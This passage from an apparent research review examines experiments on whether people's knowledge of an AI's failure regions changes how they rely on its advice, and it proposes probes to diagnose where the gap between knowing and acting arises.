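Participants who saw the descriptions weren't significantly more accurate overall, on any task, than those who saw only the AI's answers. On the reviews and the birds, they were more accurate than people working alone. Cabrera and colleagues think the descriptions also encouraged participants to rely more on the AI for ordinary cases, where it was nearly always right. But on those cases, participants who saw only the AI's answers also did better than people working alone, and there was no significant difference between them and participants who saw the descriptions.

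Cabrera and colleagues told everyone who used the AI that it was 90% accurate, but it got only 22 of the 30 cases (73%) right. This complicates the results, because a participant who saw no descriptions had good reason to accept the AI's wrong answer about a woodpecker, even though doing so counted as over-reliance. The study also did not test comprehension. Participants could comment on patterns they had noticed, and more of those with descriptions mentioned the AI's failures, but the comments were inconsistent. With about 23 people per group after exclusions, and five cases in each failure group, the study could easily have missed moderate effects.

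Participants with and without descriptions rated the AI similarly on trust, helpfulness and how likely they were to use it again, so these ratings wouldn't have revealed the change in how people handled the woodpeckers.

In this study, descriptions of where an AI fails improved accuracy over the AI's answers alone in one failure group, in one domain. The study didn't measure verification separately. Blanchard and colleagues overstate these results in their 2026 review, where they write that the descriptions improved error verification and appropriate reliance across three domains.

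### Ready-made rules and practice

Half of the participants in the 2021 question-answering experiment had failed to write accurate rules, so the next step was to write the rules for them. In *Effective Human-AI Teams via Learned Natural Language Rules and Onboarding*, Mozannar, Lee and colleagues (2023) developed software that searches for kinds of cases on which people rely on the AI too much or too little. A language model then describes each kind in words, such as driving on an uncongested highway at night. These kinds of cases come from the errors of real AI systems, unlike the topics in the earlier experiment.

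In each lesson, a participant first tried an example with the AI's advice and learned whether she and the AI were right. She then read a description of the region, a recommendation to use or ignore the AI there, and the AI's and people's accuracy. At the end, she repeated the lessons whose examples she got wrong.

In one task, participants said whether a blurred photograph of a road contained a traffic light. Each condition had 50 participants, who judged 20 photographs each. The table gives their accuracy, with the standard error in brackets.

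| Condition | Accuracy |
|---|---|
| AI alone | 79.0% (0.7) |
| People alone | 78.5% (1.7) |
| AI's advice, no lessons | 77.2% (1.4) |
| AI's advice after lessons | 82.6% (1.3) |
| AI's advice after simpler lessons | 80.4% (1.4) |
| AI's advice after lessons, with recommendations on screen | 79.9% (1.4) |
| AI's advice with recommendations on screen, no lessons | 81.4% (1.8) |

The lessons raised accuracy by 5.4 points (the paper's introduction gives 5.2), and the gain remained significant after a correction for multiple comparisons. Participants who had the lessons also used the AI's answer more often, pressing the button for it on 25.5% of photographs instead of 16.5%. They took about two seconds less per photograph.

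It is less clear that the rules caused the gain. Participants given simpler lessons got practice and feedback on examples chosen by a different method, but no descriptions of the regions. They scored 2.2 points lower than those given the full lessons, with a standard error of about 1.9 points, so chance could easily explain the difference. Practice with feedback may therefore have produced part or even most of the improvement.

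The comparison group also had information about the AI's weak spots. Everyone read a card that listed the AI's accuracy on several kinds of photographs, for example 90% when there were more than five traffic lights, 62% when there were one to four, and 86% when there were none. The card would help users work out that the AI often missed lights, but it would be hard to apply as a rule because the number of lights is what they are trying to find out.

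In the other task, participants answered 15 multiple-choice exam questions with advice from GPT-3.5, a language model that OpenAI released in 2022. The model gave an answer to each question and a one-sentence explanation. People alone got 52.8% right, and the AI alone got 72.9%. People with the AI's advice got 75.0% without lessons and 74.4% with them. Mozannar and colleagues suggest that lessons added little because the explanations sometimes expressed uncertainty and because the AI was so much more accurate than the participants.

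The results of both tasks are compatible with lessons having the same small benefit, such as 3 points. The standard errors imply a 95% interval for the effect of lessons of about 2 to 9 points on traffic lights and −5 to 4 points on exam questions.

Showing a recommendation to use or ignore the AI beside each exam question seemed to do harm. Among people who had no lessons, it lowered accuracy from 75.0% to 69.8% and added six seconds per question, though the drop in accuracy was not significant after correction for multiple comparisons. Telling people when to rely on an AI doesn't automatically improve their decisions.

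The study recorded reliance but didn't test knowledge. After the task, the researchers asked participants how they had decided when to use the AI and had a language model summarise the answers. The summary gives some idea of how participants explained their choices but doesn't show whether they had learned the rules. If the lessons had no effect on exam questions, participants may have failed to learn the rules, or learned them but not followed them.

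### When knowledge and decisions change together or apart

*Anchoring Bias Affects Mental Model Formation and User Reliance in Explainable AI Systems* (Nourani, Roy and colleagues, 2021) found that people with a more accurate picture of an AI made worse use of it, which suggests that knowledge does not determine reliance. Participants checked whether people in cooking videos were following kitchen rules, with help from an AI that recognised activities in the videos. Some first saw rules that the AI handled well, while others first saw rules it handled badly.

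Participants who first saw the AI's strengths judged its abilities more accurately, but they relied on it too readily and made more errors. Those who first saw its weaknesses underestimated it but made fewer errors, because they relied more on themselves. Since the order of the cases had opposite effects on the accuracy of people's beliefs and of their decisions, a researcher who measured only one would have recommended the wrong order for the other.

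That result doesn't prove that anyone acted against their beliefs. Users who underestimate an AI and do the work themselves are acting on their beliefs, and their extra effort can improve the result even though those beliefs are wrong. To find a knowledge-reliance gap, the researchers would also have needed to measure how well participants thought they could do alone.

He, Kuiper and Gadiraju's 2023 experiment with logical reasoning problems shows that people's beliefs about their own performance are important to how they rely on an AI. Among its 249 participants, those who overestimated their performance tended to rely too little on the AI, which is consistent with that belief. The researchers also tested a tutorial that showed participants the AI's advice could be wrong. It helped them judge their own performance more accurately, and those who had overestimated themselves then relied on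 the AI more appropriately. However, the tutorial could make reliance worse for people who had underestimated themselves.

The tutorial experiment measured decisions and at least one of the beliefs behind them, and both improved for one group. This is evidence that changing what people believe can change what they do. But the beliefs were about overall ability, so the experiment doesn't show whether people can use knowledge of a particular failure region.

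In *To Err Is AI!*, He, Bharos and Gadiraju (2024) asked people to look for faults in an AI system, as a programmer debugs software, in the hope that this would help them judge its advice. The experiment, with 234 participants, measured both their estimates of the AI's performance and their reliance on it. The exercise didn't make reliance more appropriate. Participants relied on the AI less afterwards, and the researchers suggest that seeing its weaknesses early may have put them off. If so, they became more cautious about its advice in general, rather than only where it was likely to be wrong.

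In a 2026 cover-letter experiment by Rismani and colleagues, people who had learned how the writing assistant worked left more errors in their letters than people who had not. They also found the assistant easier to use and tended to accept a higher proportion of its flawed suggestions. But they had not learned where it made mistakes, so they may have known no better than the others which suggestions to check.

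The sample was also small. Rismani and colleagues first ran a pilot study with eight people and found the opposite result. In the pilot, 11% of the suggestions accepted by people who had learned how the assistant worked contained grammatical errors, compared with 22% for people who had learned only how to use it. The researchers calculated that 19 people per group would be enough to detect a difference that large in the main study, and they recruited 48 people in total. The main study was therefore likely to detect an effect only if it was large. The reversal between the two studies is a reason to wait for a replication before concluding that understanding an AI better makes people less careful.

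### Ratings, confidence and warnings

A large 2026 experiment measured how people rated an AI after a disclosure, but not what they did afterward. Ventura and colleagues had 418 people in the UK evaluate an AI that assesses photographs of skin lesions for signs of melanoma, a type of skin cancer. Each participant saw the AI's output for 15 lesions, including a melanoma score, a reliability score for the prediction, and a map of the areas that influenced it.

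Before the task, participants received one of five introductions. The most basic had no examples. Three others added examples of confident predictions, unconfident predictions, or one of each. The fifth had one example of each and also showed that slightly rotating, blurring or brightening a photograph of a lesion could greatly change the AI's prediction.

Participants noticed this disclosure. On a five-point check of whether they had taken in the introduction, those who saw the disclosure averaged 3.99, against 3.40 for everyone else. For each lesion, participants also rated how much they trusted the prediction, how trustworthy it was and how accurate they thought it was. These ratings differed between people who saw the fullest introduction and those who saw the plainest, even after the researchers controlled for factors such as participants' general tendency to trust AI.

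A 30-item questionnaire about trust in the AI system gave a different result. The same two groups differed at first, but not significantly once the researchers added those controls. Ratings of particular predictions may therefore detect effects that a general trust scale misses.

Even the ratings of individual predictions don't show that the disclosure itself caused the difference, because the fullest introduction also contained two examples that the plainest one lacked. Ventura and colleagues found no significant difference in these ratings between the fullest introduction and the one with the same two types of example but no disclosure.

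The disclosure also didn't describe a failure region that participants could use. Someone can know that small distortions can change a prediction without knowing which of 15 lesions the AI has misjudged. The reliability score might have helped participants identify those errors, but all of them saw it, so the groups didn't differ in that information.

Ratings of trust and trustworthiness also correlated at 0.93, and both correlated at about 0.9 with estimated accuracy. The accuracy question comes closest to a test of knowledge because the top tenth of participants at estimating accuracy earned a £1.50 bonus, but participants may have treated all three questions as one. The study can show that an introduction changed what people said about predictions, but it provides no evidence about reliance because participants never had to decide whether to follow the AI.

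People's confidence in their own knowledge is an even poorer substitute for either measure. In *Are You Sure?*, Li, Dai and colleagues (2026) studied 303 people working with AI agents, systems that carry out tasks such as managing email or screening job applications. The agents had problems that could mislead their users. Although 75.3% of participants felt confident that they could perceive the risks of AI, only 8.6% noticed that something was wrong, and 2.7% identified the problem correctly.

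Li and colleagues conclude that awareness of risk often fails to lead to protective behaviour. The gap between 75.3% and 2.7% supports a narrower claim, because it compares confidence with detection. People who overestimate their ability to spot a problem may have no knowledge to act on. Over 90% of participants who did perceive the risk reported being more cautious afterwards, but these self-reports don't show what they decided to do.

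General warnings have had little effect in the research Blanchard and colleagues reviewed on chatbots that organisations offer to customers, patients or staff. In one experiment, medical students who saw the standard warning that ChatGPT can make mistakes followed its diagnostic advice about as much as students who saw no warning. In another, by Spearing and colleagues, drawing attention to the source of information made people more sceptical of AI in general but did not significantly reduce the influence of particular false claims that an AI had generated.

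The second of these compares measures that differ in scope, so it may not show a gap between what people believe and what they do. Someone can be sceptical about AI in general and still believe a particular claim. Blanchard and colleagues note that none of the studies they reviewed deliberately compared more and less error-prone types of content. Research on these advisors therefore can't yet show whether people who know where an AI tends to be wrong are more careful in those areas.

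### What each study measured

A study's conclusions can't go further than its measurements. In the table, "knowledge" covers beliefs about oneself as well as about the AI.

| Study | Knowledge | Reliance | What it can support |
|---|---|---|---|
| Victor and colleagues, 2018 | Not tested for each driver | Whether drivers avoided an object | Instructions about limits don't reliably prevent over-reliance |
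| Mozannar and colleagues, 2021 | Written rules, rated blind | Questions given to an AI whose answers were hidden | People can write accurate rules and still delegate poorly |
| Nourani and colleagues, 2021 | Beliefs about the AI's competence | Decisions with the AI's help | A more accurate view of an AI can accompany worse decisions |
| Cabrera and colleagues, 2023 | Open comments only | Accuracy with and without descriptions | A description beside the case can help, but did so in one failure group of six |
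| Mozannar and colleagues, 2023 | Not tested | Accuracy and use of the AI's answer | Lessons can improve decisions, though practice may explain part of the gain |
| He and colleagues, 2023 (tutorial) | Estimates of own performance | Two-stage decisions | Correcting people's view of themselves can improve reliance for some and worsen it for others |
| He and colleagues, 2024 (debugging) | Estimates of the AI's performance | Decisions before and after the exercise | Looking for an AI's faults can reduce reliance without making it more appropriate |
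| Ventura and colleagues, 2026 | Accuracy estimates and a self-rated check | Not measured | An introduction can change ratings of predictions without a clear change in general trust |
| Rismani and colleagues, 2026 | Understanding of how the system works | Suggestions accepted and errors left in | Understanding how a system works may not help people catch its errors |
| Li and colleagues, 2026 | Self-rated confidence | Whether users noticed a problem | Confidence about spotting AI risks is a poor guide to spotting them |
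| Blanchard and colleagues, 2026 | Rarely measured in the studies reviewed | Measured in all 18 studies reviewed | General warnings have weak and mixed effects on reliance |

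## Finding which step between knowing and acting failed

The user in the wildlife-camera example named partly hidden animals as the AI's weak spot, yet she switched to its answer in five of seven disagreements over them. If this gap remains after the checks for weak and mismatched measures, an employer who wants to close it still needs to know why she switched.

The table gives five explanations. Each has its own *probe*, a question or a change to the task that tests one step.

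| Explanation | Probe | Pattern it predicts |
|---|---|---|
| She has forgotten the rule | Ask for the rule again after the last photograph | She can't state it, and she switches more as the task goes on |
| She doesn't recognise the case | "Is this a kind of photograph that the AI often gets wrong?" | She answers "no" where she switches, mostly on borderline cases |
| She knows the rule, but this answer looks right | "How likely is it that the AI is right about this photograph?" | She recognises the case but still gives the AI a high chance |
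| She doubts herself more than she doubts the AI | "How likely is it that your own answer is right?" | She gives the AI a low chance and herself a lower one |
| She expects an error, but overriding costs effort or brings responsibility | Make overriding easier or harder | She rates her own answer higher, accepts the AI's anyway, and does so less when overriding is easy |

Two of these patterns may not involve a mistake. If the user rates her own answer below the AI's, she is acting on her beliefs when she switches to the AI's answer. Her self-doubt may be unjustified, which the researcher can check by comparing her confidence with her accuracy.

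She may also have a good reason to think a particular answer is right. The researcher can check by counting how often the AI was right on the hidden animals where she put its chance of being right at about 80%. If it was right on about 80% of them, she is good at judging its answers. If it was right on only 30%, its usual rate for hidden animals, something about those answers misled her.

A delegation task is another way to test whether the look of an answer leads a user to accept it despite what she knows about the AI's errors. Suppose a user refuses to delegate images of hidden animals to the AI before seeing its answers, but accepts those answers once she sees them. She must recognise these images and expect errors on them in general, so something in the answers probably changed her mind.

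### The user's five failures

Suppose the user answers the probe questions right after each final decision and states the rule correctly at the end of the task. Her confidence in her first answers was about 70% on all seven photographs, so she wasn't guessing. She counts as expecting an error if she gives the AI less than a 50% chance of being right.

| Step | Disagreements that reach it | Step succeeds | Step fails |
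|---|---|---|---|
| Recognising the case | 7 | 4 | 3 |
| Expecting an error | 4 | 3 | 1 |
| Keeping her own answer | 3 | 2 | 1 |

Three of her five failures were in recognition, one was in expectation and one was in action. In the three cases she didn't recognise, she treated the animal as if it were in full view. She believes the AI is right 90% of the time when the animal is in full view, so switching was sensible given that mistake.

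Teaching her the rule again would not help, because she can already state it. She might benefit from practice with borderline photographs, such as a fox with one leg behind a fern, or from an on-screen label that marks hidden animals. The researcher should first check how well the AI does on borderline photographs. If it gets most of them right, the fault is in the researcher's definition of the failure region, not in the user's judgement.

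Better recognition would not remove all three of those failures, because some of the newly recognised cases would fail at a later step. If she recognised all seven and the later steps succeeded as often as before, she would keep her own answer in

7 × 3/4 × 2/3 = 3.5

cases on average instead of two. Perfect expectation would raise the number to 4 × 2/3, or about 2.7, and perfect action would raise it to three. Recognition is still the best single step to improve, but the gain is 1.5 cases and not three.

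The diagnosis also depends on her confidence ratings. Suppose that in the one case where she expected an error and switched anyway, she had given her own answer a 25% chance of being correct and the AI's a 30% chance. That switch would come from self-doubt, and she would have no failures of action.

### Putting the probes on a random subset of trials

Like a quiz before the task, a probe can change the behaviour it measures, because asking the recognition question before the final answer reminds the user of the rule. Asking afterwards avoids this, but a user who has just accepted the AI's answer may justify her choice by saying the answer was probably right, which makes a failure of action look like a failure of expectation. The question may also be the only reason she recognises the hidden animal. The researcher would then wrongly record that she had recognised it before answering, and conclude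 that a later step failed.

The remedy is to show the probes on a random subset of photographs, for example a quarter of them, with half shown before the final answer and half after it. A separate group should see no probes, because users who have answered a few may start asking themselves the same questions on every photograph.

These comparisons can also show whether users think of what they know without being asked. Suppose users who never see a probe switch in 71% of disagreements over hidden animals, while users who see some probes switch in 68% of the disagreements without one and 45% of those where the recognition question comes before the final answer. The probes then reduce switching by three points on other photographs and by 23 points on the photographs where they appear. The 23-point drop suggests that many users can recognise a hidden animal when asked, but don't think of it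 on their own.

One user's seven disagreements are too few to show which step failed, so the researcher has to combine data from many users. With 100 users and probes on a quarter of the photographs, the researcher would ask the questions after the final answer in about 88 disagreements over hidden animals. At the rates in the example, the recognition rate would have a standard error of about five percentage points. Only about 38 cases would reach the final step, so the rate for that step would have a standard error of about eight points. Differences among users and among photographs would increase both standard errors.

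### Knowledge that people have but don't use

Educational psychologists use the term *inert knowledge* for knowledge that people seem to have but don't use to solve problems. *Inert Knowledge* (Renkl, Mandl and Gruber, 1996) sorts explanations for it into three types, all of which could apply to a user who can state a rule about the AI's errors but doesn't use it.

- *Metaprocess explanations* locate the trouble in how people access their knowledge. The user knows what a hidden animal is but doesn't stop to ask whether she is looking at one.
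- *Structure-deficit explanations* locate it in the knowledge itself, which is not in a form that people can apply. She has learned the phrase "partly hidden" but not which photographs it covers.
- *Situatedness explanations* treat knowledge as tied to the context in which people acquired it. She can use the rule on the briefing screen, with photographs like those in the briefing, but not in the task.

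Each type predicts a different response to the recognition question. If access is the problem, a user will answer correctly when asked and switch less. If the structure of her knowledge is the problem, she will often answer wrongly even when asked, as the user in the example did on three photographs. If her knowledge is tied to the context where she learned it, she will do better when the test looks like the briefing than when it looks like the task, even with the same photographs. An employer would address the first problem with a prompt, the second with practice on varied examples, and the third with training inside the working system.

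A small German experiment shows how large the gap between explaining and doing can be. In *Hilft Wissen bei der Identifikation und Kontrolle eines komplexen ökonomischen Systems?*, Renkl, Gruber and colleagues (1994) had 18 business students, all at or near the end of their degrees, and 17 psychology or education students run a simulated jeans factory. Each simulated month, they chose how much to produce and what price to charge, competing with one other firm. Everyone first learned the basic economic concepts, took a test on them, and explored the simulation for half an hour.

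The business students made an average profit of 401,000 marks, and the other students made 804,000. Yet after the task, the business students gave better explanations of how to make a profit in the simulation (3.9 against 3.0 on the researchers' combined rating). The quality of people's explanations was not significantly related to their profit in either group.

The researchers conclude that the business students had knowledge they could talk about but hardly apply. That may be right, but the students had chosen what to study, so the groups could have differed in other ways. With so few people, a correlation had to exceed about 0.4 to be significant, so the experiment could easily have missed a moderate relationship. The raters also gave credit for mentioning relevant concepts and the links between them, which may not be what a player needs to know to set next month's price.

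Research on inert knowledge began with school and work tasks in which people already want to find the right answer. Gräsel (1999), in *Die Rolle des Wissens beim Umwelthandeln*, applies the idea to environmental behaviour, where that motivation can't be assumed. She separates planning an action from carrying it out, and argues that the second also takes practical know-how and some incentive in the situation. Users of an AI system may likewise expect an error and still accept the answer, either because they don't know what to replace it with or because nothing rewards the effort. In a two-stage task users always have an answer of their own to keep, so a lack of know-how is a more likely explanation in one-stage tasks.

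### Answers that look right

A user can recognise a case, remember the rule and still decide that this answer is an exception. Language models make this more likely because their wrong answers often read as well as their right ones. Ibrahim and colleagues note in their review that these models can state invented facts as fluently and confidently as true ones, and can imitate experts by adding citations and a clear structure. They argue that users can mistake this polish for reliability.

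An experiment could test this by randomly showing each user one of two versions of the same wrong answer, one plain and the other detailed and assured. If polish is responsible, users who see the assured version should rate the answer as more likely to be right than users who see the plain one, but both groups should recognise the case equally often.

*AI, Take the Wheel* (Gor, Sung and colleagues, 2026) used a trivia tournament with 23 experienced players and 16 AI systems to study what people look for in an AI's explanations. In one part of each game, a team agreed on an answer without help, then saw the answers of two AI teammates, each with a confidence score and an explanation, and gave a final answer.

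The researchers measured 57 features of the explanations. For each feature, they tested how well it predicted whether the AI was right and how well it predicted whether the team chose that AI's answer.

| What the feature predicts | Feature | Accuracy of prediction |
|---|---|---|
| Whether the AI was right | Understanding of the question | 76% |
| Whether the AI was right | Coherence of the reasoning | 72% |
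| Whether the team chose the answer | Presence of quotations | 70% |
| Whether the team chose the answer | Similarity in meaning | 66% |
| Whether the team chose the answer | Word overlap | 63% |

Only one feature, whether the explanation rested on evidence from the question, was among the six best predictors of both. In one game, one AI gave the same answer as the team's guess, with a stated confidence of 95%, while the other gave a different answer with 80%. A player preferred the second AI's citation because it came from the question, and the team correctly switched to that AI's answer.

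These results fit the idea that people judge answers by easily visible signs that are poor evidence of correctness. But the results are weaker evidence for this than they appear. A randomly chosen AI teammate was right 59% of the time, so always predicting "right" would be correct about that often. Also, a language model rated how well each explanation reflected an understanding of the question, and a model that knows the answer may rate explanations higher simply because they are correct.

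The players also seldom cited explanations as their reason for revising an answer. One of the researchers, who had experience of trivia tournaments, watched recordings of the games and noted the reasons teams gave. Teams cited agreement between AIs in 55% of decisions, their own knowledge in 35%, and explanations in 4%. Quotations may therefore accompany the answers teams choose without being the reason for the choice.

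Agreement can mislead people too. When one AI repeated a team's wrong answer and the other gave the right one, the team failed to adopt the right answer 64.5% of the time. Gor and colleagues call this confirmation bias, but a team that went with the majority would do the same, and that is often sensible. To show a bias, the researchers would have to compare how much weight teams gave such agreement with how often the shared answer was right.

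The tournament provides little evidence about over-reliance, because these players gave up a right answer for an AI's wrong one only 1.7% of the time. The researchers didn't test what players knew about the AIs' weaknesses, but they found that teams silenced their AI teammates up to 30% more often on topics where the AIs did badly, such as music and spatial reasoning. Teams made that choice before seeing an answer, so they seem to have used some knowledge of which topics were risky.

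Convincing AI answers can't explain every gap between what users know and how they rely on the AI. In the 2021 question-answering experiment by Mozannar and colleagues, participants with accurate rules about the AI's errors delegated poorly even though they couldn't see its answers. They may have failed to recognise the topics of some questions, but the experiment didn't test this.

Users' actions on the screen can give clues without researchers having to ask them anything. In *Behavioral Indicators of Overreliance During Interaction with Conversational Language Models*, Liu, Zhou and colleagues (2026) recorded the clicks, scrolling and typing of 77 people as they used a chatbot to rank survival items, summarise an article and plan a trip. The researchers had inserted plausible errors into the chatbot's answers. People who let more of these errors into their work tended to skip the task instructions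 and copy whole sections of the answers, while those who let in fewer tended to read the task carefully first and edit what they pasted.

Some of the participants who relied heavily on the chatbot hesitated over a false answer and asked follow-up questions, but then accepted it. They must have had some doubt. The chatbot's replies may have removed that doubt, which would be a failure of expectation, or the participants may have accepted the answer while still doubting it, which would be a failure of action. Logs alone can't show which happened, but researchers could tell by asking participants how likely they thought the answer was to be right, both before and after the follow-up questions.

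### The cost of checking and the cost of overriding

Vasconcelos, Jörke and colleagues (2022), in *Explanations Can Reduce Overreliance on AI Systems During Decision-Making*, argue that people accept wrong advice when finding the error would take more effort than it is worth. They tested this in five studies with 731 people. Participants had to find which of four exits a maze led to, with help from a simulated AI whose accuracy was usually 80%. Some also saw the AI's path through the maze as an explanation. When the AI was wrong, its path went through a wall, so anyone who followed the path closely could spot the mistake.

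| What the researchers changed | Effect on how often people accepted wrong advice |
|---|---|
| Larger maze, no explanation | More often in medium mazes than in easy ones |
| Path highlighted on the maze | Less often in hard mazes, no clear change in easy or medium ones |
| Path in words ("left, up, right") instead of highlighted | More often |
| Bonus of $0.50 instead of $0.01 for each correct maze | Less often |

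In another study, participants chose between seeing an explanation and earning more. They gave up about 19 more credits out of 100 for an explanation that highlighted the path than for a written one. This fits the argument that people value explanations for the effort they save.

These results are good evidence about the burden of *checking*, because the researchers varied both effort and reward themselves. The comparison between written and highlighted paths is less secure, because the researchers recruited the people who saw written paths separately, after the first study. All of the studies are weaker evidence about the burden of *overriding*. A participant who accepts a wrong exit because the maze is too tedious to check doesn't know that the exit is wrong, so she isn't choosing to accept a known error.

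One exploratory condition comes closer to testing the last step. The path turned blue wherever the AI had gone through a wall, which made the mistake obvious. Participants accepted wrong advice 0% of the time. Vasconcelos and colleagues suggest that people are unlikely to agree with an AI if they know it is wrong.

Only 15 people took part in that condition. If one person in six were willing to accept an answer they knew to be wrong, a sample of 15 would include no such person about 6% of the time. Overriding was also easy, since participants only had to choose another exit and nobody would blame them for it. And a path through a wall is certainly wrong, whereas a user who knows about a failure region knows only that an answer there is probably wrong. In the hotel-review task by Cabrera and colleagues, a note that the AI was 20% accurate on a kind of review brought no significant gain, so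 people may override an answer when they are certain it is wrong but not when they know only that it is likely to be.

To test the last step, a researcher has to change how much effort it takes to override the AI after users have studied the photograph and given their own answers. One group could keep its answer with a single click, while another would have to type a sentence of justification. To test the effect of responsibility, the researcher could tell a random half of users that a supervisor will review every case in which they override the AI. Reviewing every final answer, whether it came from the user or the AI, would leave users equally open to blame for accepting and overriding.

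Users in all these groups should rate the AI's chance of being right. If switching changes but the ratings don't, the cost affected users' willingness to act on what they expected. If the ratings change too, the new rule may have made users look harder at the photograph or think again about the AI. The maze studies didn't collect such ratings for each decision, so they can't show how much of the bonus's effect came from more careful checking.

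### Patterns that fit more than one explanation

Most results could come from a failure at more than one step. The table lists some likely results and, for each, an extra measurement that would help distinguish the explanations.

| Pattern | Explanations that fit | What would separate them |
|---|---|---|
| Users switch more late in the task | They forget the rule; they get tired and stop checking | Ask for the rule at the end; give some users a break |
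| A label on hidden animals reduces switching | They had forgotten the rule; they had not recognised the cases; the label gives them an excuse to override | Compare the label with a general reminder of the rule; vary whether a supervisor reviews overrides |
| A larger bonus reduces switching | They become more willing to override; they look more carefully and recognise more cases | See whether answers to the recognition question improve too |
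| Users switch most on photographs they find hard | They doubt themselves; they can't see enough to notice that something hides the animal | Compare confident and unconfident answers among cases they recognise |
| Users rate the AI's answer highly after accepting it | The answer convinced them; they are justifying their choice; they never believed the briefing | Ask before the decision on some trials; ask for the AI's accuracy on hidden animals in general |

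A switch can also have more than one cause. A user who is 55% sure of her own answer may keep it when the AI's answer is plain and give it up when the AI sounds certain, although neither her doubt nor the AI's tone would have been enough alone. The researcher can study both causes together by choosing photographs that users find easy or hard and randomly wording the AI's answers plainly or confidently. If confident wording increases switching only on the hard photographs, fixing either problem could prevent many of the same mistakes.
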